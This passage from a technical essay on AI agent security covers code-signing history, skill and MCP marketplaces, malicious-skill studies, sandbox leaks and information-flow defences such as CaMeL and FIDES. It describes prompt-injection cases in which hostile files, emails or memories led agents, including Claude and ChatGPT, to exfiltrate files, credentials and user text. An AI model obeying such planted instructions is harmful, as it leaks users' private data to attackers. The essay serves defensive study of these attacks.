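Revocation can still protect later victims if someone is willing to use it. In 2005, Internet Explorer didn't offer to install an ActiveX control if its signature was missing, invalid or revoked. VeriSign issued almost all the certificates, so Edelman (2005) argued in *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* that the company could stop much of the unwanted software that websites pushed on their visitors. But revoking a certificate was a business decision for VeriSign, which sold certificates to the publishers of that software.

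### Honest controls in hostile pages

Exploder was unusual, since few ActiveX controls were openly malicious. The CERT Coordination Center was much more concerned about attackers misusing honest publishers' controls.

*A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) describes a signed control called IntraApp, which a small software company wrote for use inside a firm's network. It displayed icons on a web page and ran the matching program on the user's computer when the user clicked "Run". A configuration file listed the programs, and the web page specified where to find it. Anyone could therefore put the control on their own page with their own configuration file, show a harmless-looking icon and run any program they chose.

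IntraApp worked exactly as its author intended, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Microsoft's own gallery of controls offered a demonstration version for several months. Hopwood contacted the author, who had never considered that an attacker might write the configuration file. The author also thought that signing the control meant only that he had written it, not that he took responsibility for what it did.

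Large publishers made similar mistakes. Office 2000 included a control, correctly signed by Microsoft, that demonstrated Office features when users asked for help. It could operate Office's menus, and Microsoft had marked it as safe for web pages to use. The CERT Coordination Center's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000) explains that a hostile page could make the control turn off macro warnings and then open a document containing malicious macros. With the default settings of Internet Explorer 5 and Outlook 2000, an email could do the same without the user opening an attachment or agreeing to anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw by removing the control's demonstration feature.

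Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Scripting Security Hazards*, acknowledged that a trusted program is not necessarily safe. Its example was Microsoft Word, which is trustworthy when a user operates it but can delete files when a malicious script does.

Repairing a faulty control didn't remove the danger, because the old version still had a valid signature. An attacker could keep a copy and offer it from another website, and the user would see the honest publisher's name. Hopwood found that the attacker could also replace a newer version on the user's machine by claiming a high version number on the web page, because the browser didn't compare that number with the control's real one. Signatures with a trusted timestamp never expired. An authority couldn't revoke a single control, only the publisher's certificate, and the publisher then had to sign all its other controls again.

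### Full rights for signed applets

Java's designers had a sandbox, so they could have used signatures more cautiously, but at first they didn't. Sun's *Java Security Architecture* explains that Java 1.1 treated a signed applet as local code if the receiving machine recognised the signer's key as trusted. *The Java Tutorial* says that Sun's applet viewer ran trusted signed applets with "the same full rights as local applications".

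The signature was evidence of who had written the applet, but Java used it to decide what the applet was allowed to do. A bug in an honest publisher's applet became far more dangerous once the user trusted the publisher.

Java 2 separated the two decisions. The machine's owner could write a policy that gave signed code particular permissions, such as access to one directory. Local programs went through the same checks, although the owner could give any of them every permission. Netscape's browser had moved in the same direction by 1997, with dialogs that described the privileges an applet requested, but Hopwood noted that the browser offered only coarse choices in practice.

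It also matters which files a signature covers. Java packed an applet's files into an archive, and the format did not require a signature to cover all of them. An attacker could add an unsigned file to a signed archive and use it to exploit the signed code. Hopwood, who had helped define the format, wrote that he and his colleagues had probably put too much emphasis on making it general.

### What registries and badges check now

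Most schemes for vouching for agent tools check who controls a name or a key. The official registry for MCP servers, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists servers and where to find them. Each server's name begins with a namespace. To publish a server under `io.github.alice`, a person has to log in to GitHub as alice. To publish under `com.example`, they have to prove they control example.com, for instance by adding a record to the domain's settings. If a server's entry points to a package, the package has to contain the same server name, which prevents people from listing someone else's package as their own.

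An MCP bundle packs a local server into one file that a user can install in one step. The developer can sign the file but doesn't have to. Marketplaces for software extensions give badges to publishers whose identity they have checked. The table lists what each scheme covers. The registry's rules listed there date from its preview and may have become stricter since.

| Scheme | What it checks | What it leaves open |
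|---|---|---|
| Namespace in the MCP registry | The publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name | Whether the code is safe, and what a remote server does |
| Signed MCP bundle | Which key signed the file, and that the file is unchanged | Who holds the key, if the developer made their own certificate |
| Verified-publisher badge in the marketplace for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor | The publisher controls a web domain and has published there for at least six months | Whether a particular extension or update is safe |
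| List of tools in a skill's header | Nothing, because the author writes it | What the skill's scripts can do |

The list in the last row resembles a permission system because a skill's author uses it to name the tools that the skill may use. In at least one major agent, however, the list removes the permission prompts for those tools without blocking any others. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared such lists with the contents of the skills. Only 770 of 6,061 skills had a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. The format also has no way to declare that a skill reads passwords or other credentials.

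Signing a skill would only guarantee that the user received the inaccurate list exactly as the author wrote it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor should instead inspect the skill, write its own list of what the skill can do, and sign that list together with the exact version it inspected. The signature would then show that the skill had been inspected, as well as where it came from. The inspection could still miss something, and the researchers have not built or tested such a system.

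Most skills arrive with none of these assurances. The large community marketplaces mainly collect skills from public GitHub projects. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major skill marketplaces do not require a review before publication. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a language model, did have to pass one, but OpenAI closed them in April 2024.

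### ClawHavoc

Li and colleagues write that a coordinated campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in ClawHub, a major community marketplace, to steal users' credentials. The campaign, known as ClawHavoc, reportedly used only twelve publisher accounts, an average of nearly 100 skills per account.

Another count of ClawHub from the same month is much lower. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed that 76 were malicious. They checked flagged skills by hand but didn't have time to check them all, and attackers were still uploading more, so 76 is a minimum for early February and doesn't contradict the larger number. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published its report.

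Li and colleagues describe a later attack campaign, in July 2026, that reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. It collected login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens from developers' computers and from servers that automatically build and test software.

### Five rates that measure different things

Several teams have tried to measure how common dangerous skills and servers are. Their results range from 0.16% to 26.1%, largely because they counted different things.

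Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, in December 2025. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use. Their scanner used fixed rules and language-model classifiers to look for 14 patterns, such as hidden instructions or code that sends data to an outside address. It found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the skills. In a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of its alarms were correct.

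But the team uses "vulnerability" to cover malicious code, careless code and anything that might enable harm, because the scanner couldn't reliably tell them apart. A skill that installs a library without specifying its version counts as vulnerable, and a skill for legitimate security testing may too. Li and colleagues quote the 26.1% as a share of 42,447 skills, but 42,447 was the number collected before filtering.

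An overlapping team looked for proof of malice a month later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and narrowed them down in stages:

1. Rules and a language model searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, and selected 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these several times in a container that held fake passwords and keys. They recorded its network connections, system calls and changes to files.
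3. In 762 cases, they saw a warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container.
4. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

The marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills after the team reported them. These make up 0.16% of the collection, but the true share could be higher because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that the first stage did not select. The team could also have missed skills that waited longer than the 60-second limit before attacking.

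| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Skills with any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% of 31,132 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Skills with a pattern rated high severity | 5.2% of 31,132 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Skills confirmed as malicious after running suspects | 0.16% of 98,380 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Skills that a model-based system rated suspicious or malicious | 5.4% of 6,309 |
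| Study of MCP servers cited by Rashidi | Servers with signs of tool poisoning | 5.5% of 1,899 |

Three of these rates are close to 5%, but they don't confirm one another. The MCP figure is for a different kind of software. Pandey and colleagues regard the similarity between their 5.4% and the earlier 5.2% as weak evidence that both are about right. But the earlier team had said its high-severity patterns strongly suggested malicious intent, and a month later the other study could confirm malice in only about one-thirtieth of that share on the same two marketplaces. Most of the gap probably comes from harmless skills that looked suspicious, although the other study must also have missed some attacks.

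The 26.1% is therefore better evidence of how many skills deserve a closer look, not a reliable estimate of how likely a skill is to be an attack. None of these rates shows a user's risk, which depends on how often people install each skill.

### Two marketplaces with different rules

Comparing marketplaces might show whether their checks reduce the number of malicious skills. Pandey and colleagues examined 3,947 skills from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub in July and August 2026. According to its documentation, skillsmp automatically scans skills when a user installs them, while ClawHub's documentation describes no mandatory review before publication. The researchers didn't test either arrangement.

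One language model read each skill's files, and an agent then ran nearly all of the skills in a sandbox while the system recorded what happened. For most skills, a model from another company judged the recording. The researchers defined risk as how much damage a skill could do with the access it used, and they measured it separately from signs of malice.

| | skillsmp | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with signs of malice | 6.6% | 3.6% |
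| Skills with significant risk | 39.0% | 65.6% |

The marketplace that documents a scan had more skills with signs of malice, but Pandey and colleagues decline to rank the two. They chose skills by GitHub stars on one marketplace and by downloads on the other. ClawHub's rate was 6.3% in a sample of 862 of its skills and fell to 3.6% when they added 1,500 more. ClawHub also seems to have fewer skills that consist only of written guidance, which would raise its share of risky skills regardless of its rules.

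The study has other limitations. About a third of the skills that showed signs of malice were openly published as tools for attacking computers, which a security tester might want. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, only 84% got the same verdict. Metano Labs, the company that employs three of the five researchers, built the scanner, and nobody outside the study has evaluated it. A better comparison would follow one marketplace before and after it introduced a new rule.

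### What an identity check would have changed

ClawHavoc is the best argument for making publishers identify themselves. If twelve accounts published the malicious skills, a marketplace that verified each account could have removed about 100 skills by closing one account. The attacker would then have needed another verified identity to continue. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that one attacker was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills in their study and used a template to impersonate well-known brands. A namespace check would have stopped that attacker from publishing under a brand's real domain, though not under a similar-looking one.

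This benefit depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw attackers republish the same malicious skill under new accounts, so closing accounts achieves little when anyone can replace them for free. Requiring publishers to prove they control a web domain adds a few dollars and some delay. Checking official documents would be a bigger obstacle for attackers, but it would also discourage hobbyists who want to share a small script. McLain's case shows that a person willing to use their own name could pass either check.

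Signatures are more useful after installation. A harness can record the digest of the skill a user approved and refuse to load anything else, which is called pinning. When the publisher releases an update, the harness can check that the same key signed it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's GitHub account but doesn't have the signing key then can't send users an update.

The harness also needs a way to learn when a skill has been revoked. Removing the 157 malicious skills from the marketplaces stopped new users from finding them, but it didn't delete copies already installed. A harness could check a list of withdrawn skills each time it starts. The list should identify individual versions, so that one bad release doesn't disable everything from the same publisher, as happened with ActiveX. It should also include old versions with known flaws, even if their signatures are still valid.

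### Tools that change after approval

Pinning a skill's folder protects only what is in the folder. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that relied on other software, or 99%, had at least one dependency without a fixed version. Such a skill's files could stay the same, and its signature remain valid, while the next installation downloaded a different library.

Some skills also fetch their instructions over the network. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that ran every few hours and told the agent to download new versions of the skill's instruction files. The site's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, could have used it to send orders to the agents of 1.5 million users. A reviewer who approved the skill would have seen only that day's instructions. About 2.9% of ClawHub's skills similarly depended on outside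 content, as did 21% of the confirmed malicious ones.

A remote MCP server is harder still to pin, because its code never reaches the host. The user approves an address and a set of tool descriptions. The harness can keep a digest of the descriptions and ask the user again if they change, which would catch a server that later added hidden instructions to them. But if a mail server's operator starts keeping a copy of every message without changing the "send" tool's description, the harness can't detect it, because it still receives the same descriptions and the same kind of replies.

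In 1997, Hopwood recommended a similar arrangement as an improvement on signed code. He wanted browsers to authenticate the website that delivered a control instead of the control itself. A publisher could then withdraw a faulty control at once by taking it off the site, and attackers would have no signed copies to reuse. Remote MCP servers have these advantages, but an operator who can repair a flaw for every user in one step can also introduce one that way. For a tool that handles private data, a pinned local copy in a sandbox is usually safer, provided someone keeps it up to date.

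### Hostile text through an honest skill

A skill can also cause harm even when its publisher is honest, its signature is valid and none of its files have changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetched content that outsiders could write, as did 9 of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh. If that content includes a prompt injection, the skill delivers it to the agent, much as IntraApp ran the programs in a stranger's configuration file.

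The attack does the most damage when the agent can also read private data and send messages out. Pandey and colleagues found this combination in 628 of the 6,309 skills, about one in ten. They did not see any of these skills leak data, but they recommend that marketplaces review such skills by hand, since there are few enough to read.

Suppose the agent with the failing test uses a signed skill that collects bug reports from the project's website. The developer can use the signature to check that the skill is the version the team reviewed. But anyone can still write a bug report, so the skill should run in the same sandbox, with the same narrow credential, as it would without a signature.

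## What harm is possible while the sandbox holds?

A sandbox can work as designed and still let data leak, because a useful program has to send its results somewhere. Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, long before Java. He wanted to confine a program so that it could pass information only to the program that called it.

Suppose a customer gives confidential figures to a tax program that someone else wrote. The program could save a copy where its author can read it. It could also hide a number in its bill, which the author receives anyway. If both of those are blocked, it could slow the machine down at certain moments while another program measures the delay. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. If the tax program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the host has to confine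 that program too. According to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the customer will generally see no sign that anything has leaked.

Java's designers mostly avoided harmful leaks by giving applets little data worth leaking. An applet that drew a chart couldn't read the user's files, so it mattered less that it could send data to a server. Safe-Tcl's designers were similarly wary of letting one applet both read local files and contact outside machines.

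An agent can't do much useful work under that rule. The agent with the failing test has to read private code and contact a model provider, and probably a package registry too. An assistant that answers email needs access to the mailbox and a way to send messages.

### A leak through an approved service

In May 2026, Anthropic disclosed a leak of this kind in Claude Cowork, which runs the model's code in a virtual machine. A filter allowed network requests only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work.

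An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit that approval. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

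The virtual machine had held, and the filter had worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain allows access to every function available there. It had approved its own service so that Claude could call the model, but this also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Lampson's problem with called programs applies here, because the sandboxed code could call a service that would pass the files to someone else.

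To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also rejects requests that would make the service fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that took full control of the virtual machine could therefore presumably interfere with the proxy.

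Other operators face the same problem with services they don't run. An agent may need a code-hosting site to fetch its project, but an attacker can open an account there too. A list of domain names can't distinguish the attacker's account from the project's, so the operator needs a proxy that can parse requests to the site. The shared package registry in the OpenAI incident caused a similar problem because agents could use it for more than downloading libraries.

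### Hostile instructions from the user

Data also left through a permitted path in Anthropic's internal exercise, described earlier. An employee ran a prompt that a researcher had emailed, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliable that one attack was, not how often such attacks succeed.

Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise because staff shared it in the company's chat system to discuss it, and some internal agents read that chat. When someone pointed this out, staff added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

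### Harm to the files and the people who use them

An agent with no network access can still damage the files it is allowed to change. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-and-write, or read-and-write without deletion. The no-delete setting would have saved the password backup that other agents deleted while tidying a folder. It presumably wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting the backup with something useless, so the user also needs a copy that the agent can't access.

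An agent's code can also do harm after it leaves the sandbox. Suppose a planted comment leads the agent with the failing test to add a hostile line to a test file. The sandbox contains no login key, so the line does nothing there. But once the developer accepts the change and runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the line can read the key. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious patches to published software among the possible results of prompt injection. The victims of such a patch would include people who had never used the agent.

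An agent's code can sometimes run even if nobody runs the tests. In the Claude Code flaw described earlier, a command in a downloaded project's settings ran as soon as the developer opened the project. An agent that can write to the project could leave such a command for the next person who opens it, unless the harness protects the settings files. Developers can reduce this risk by running the project only in a sandbox until someone has read all the agent's changes, including changes to settings and build files.

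### Instructions that survive the session

Starting each session in a new sandbox removes leftover files, but many agents also keep a memory outside the sandbox. The harness loads this memory into the model's input at the start of each session, including any instructions an attacker has added to it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document or web page led the app to save the attacker's instructions as a memory. In later conversations, the app followed those instructions and sent everything the user wrote to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text.

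Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an attack by someone with access to the agent's internals, which makes it seem less practical, but in the ChatGPT case the attacker only needed the app to read a page. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more data between sessions, such as project instruction files and the saved state of scheduled tasks. It suggests checking this data with a classifier at start-up. A harness could also record which memories came from outside content and ask the user before saving them.

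### What the security team can't see

Isolation makes these attacks harder to notice. Cowork's virtual machine keeps out a company's live monitoring, so administrators have to rely on event logs.

Even a complete log may not reveal a leak. Anthropic says that once hostile text has made an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. The customer in Lampson's 1973 paper had the same difficulty. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the text reaches the model, though it acknowledges that this adds delay and misses some attacks.

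### Labels that follow the data

In each of the leaks above, the agent had permission to read the data and to use the outgoing connection, but no rule covered the combination. Information-flow control supplies such a rule by labeling data and checking the labels before the data goes anywhere.

One kind of label records whether data is trusted. If a program combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. Another kind records who may read the data. A result made from several sources may go only to people who could read all of them:

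readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann, Ben and Chen may read a report, and Ben, Chen and Dana may read an email, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies that use these labels. A trusted-action policy allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced it. A confidentiality policy allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

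Either policy could have stopped the Cowork leak, because the instructions came from an untrusted file and the attacker was not a permitted reader of the user's folder. But the confidentiality policy would have had to treat each account on Anthropic's service as a separate reader. If it had listed the whole service as one permitted reader, it would have allowed the leak, as the filter did.

### CaMeL's two models

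Anything a language model reads can affect what it writes later, so once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, all its later output is untrusted. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a way around this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). His pattern uses a privileged model to plan the work without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which can't use tools, to read that text.

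Google DeepMind's CaMeL develops this idea by having the privileged model write its plan as code. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email to be sent to a manager. Based on TechSpot's account, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan might start with `email = get_last_email()`.
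2. An interpreter runs that line and stores the email in a variable. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. The plan passes the variable to the quarantined model, which writes the summary. A planted instruction could spoil the summary, but this model has no tool for sending anything.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from an untrusted email.
5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the origin of the data against a policy. It can run the call, block it or ask the user.

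Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution to prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was an exception.

The planner has to cover every possibility in advance, because it never sees what the tools return. This is a problem when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with its policy checks off and found that the model sometimes wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file requested. An attacker who had altered the file could then control the agent, even though the planner never read it. The policy check in step 5 is therefore still needed even when the models are separated.

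### How FIDES chooses what to reveal

The planner in Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, picks one action at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. It can see trusted results, but FIDES replaces untrusted ones with variable names, which the planner can pass to tools without reading the contents.

In one example, a user asks the agent to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event:

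1. The planner calls the mail tool and gets back variable names in place of the messages.
2. It asks a quarantined model whether the messages contain a meeting request. The answer has to be yes or no.
3. It reads the answer. This came from untrusted text, but a single yes or no can hardly carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to continue.
4. It asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into a fixed format, and stores the result in another variable.
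5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker could still invent a meeting, but couldn't make the planner send the mailbox to a stranger. The planner can also read a whole message, but FIDES marks everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted, and the policies block most consequential actions for the rest of the task.

### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

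The policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Same agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the loss, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's travel result rose from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss should shrink as models improve.

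The perfect security result depends on labels that would be harder for a real operator to produce. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Garby and colleagues report more recent figures for CaMeL, but only from its banking tasks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, with its flow checks always on.

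| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

Very few attacks got through CaMeL even without its policies, partly because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task would never include the tools or files the attacker needed. The policies stopped the remaining attacks but also kept CaMeL from completing almost half the tasks it completed without them. There were only 16 different tasks, and some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, so small differences between the systems mean little.

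Randori's planner can endorse a particular piece of untrusted data, marking it as trusted, but must decide to do so before it reads anything from outside. Without endorsement, Randori completed 54.2% of tasks with MiMo-v2.5, down from 64.6%. CaMeL completed 37.5% with policies on, so endorsement accounts for only part of Randori's lead.

Endorsement also explains Randori's two failures. In both, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file whose contents an attacker had replaced. The agent couldn't do the task without trusting the file. Labels can record where a payment request came from, but they can't show whether it is genuine. Garby and colleagues note that one of CaMeL's two failures in its original evaluation was the same case.

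### Leaks that labels miss

CaMeL's label tracking can also miss leaks. Suppose a program sets a variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. It then sends an email if `rich` is still true. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the balance is high, `rich` never changes, so it still counts as public and CaMeL allows the email. Anyone who receives it learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues point out that researchers first described this kind of leak in the 1970s.

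They found another gap outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code that CaMeL doesn't track starts a new attempt. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so a series of attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

FIDES controls the data that a tool sends but doesn't stop an observer from inferring secrets from which tools the agent calls. For example, if an agent sends a reminder only when the balance is low, anyone who sees the reminder go out can infer this, even if the text doesn't mention the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a stricter rule would block most tools once the agent had read anything secret. Their guarantee also excludes timing, so Lampson's covert channels remain open.

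Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents. They used proof-checking software to prove that its programs can't leak secrets through choices like the one about `rich`. The proof doesn't cover secrets leaked by whether a program finishes, and it assumes that a developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put a check on every tool that needs one.

### The people who write the policies

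The main objection to information-flow control is that, although software can enforce a policy perfectly, someone still has to decide which sources to trust, which actions matter and who may read what.

Setting the rules may take less work than it sounds. The two basic policies cover most tool calls in the benchmarks, and software can take the permitted readers of an email from its list of senders and recipients. An operator can therefore set rules for each tool instead of each task. But the rules still require judgement. When Kolluri and colleagues adapted FIDES to a web browser, they treated clicking and typing as consequential and scrolling as harmless. This was reasonable for the two sites they tested, but on another site scrolling might trigger an action.

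Choosing how to combine the policies is harder. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the decision to send it was trusted or the recipients were allowed to read it. This lets the user deliberately share a private file with someone who didn't already have access. But both FIDES and CaMeL treat the user's messages as trusted, so this rule would have allowed the leak in Anthropic's exercise, where the employee supplied the hostile prompt. An operator who required both conditions would block the leak, but would also block the deliberate sharing.

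When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system can ask a person to approve it. Labels reduce how often it has to ask. In tests with the model o3-mini, an agent that sought approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of its tasks without needing any approval. FIDES, which uses labels, completed 50.1%, and an improved version called Prudentia, whose planner knows the policies, completed 59.1%.

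Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but it would also cover an eleventh task added by an attacker. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject harmful actions when asked for approval, but the studies of permission prompts give little reason to expect this.

Coding agents are a particularly poor fit for these designs. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this message to this person". A command shell can do almost anything, so policy checks can't easily determine what a command will read or where its output will go. The agent with the failing test also has to read the project's code closely, and outsiders may have written some of it.

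The operator could still keep some untrusted text away from the shell by having a separate model read each bug report and return only a file name and an error type, in a fixed format. Anthropic notes that subagents can isolate untrusted content this way, but that they open a new route for prompt injection if the main agent trusts a subagent's answer more than the original text. The subagent's answer should therefore stay labeled as untrusted, like the bug report itself.
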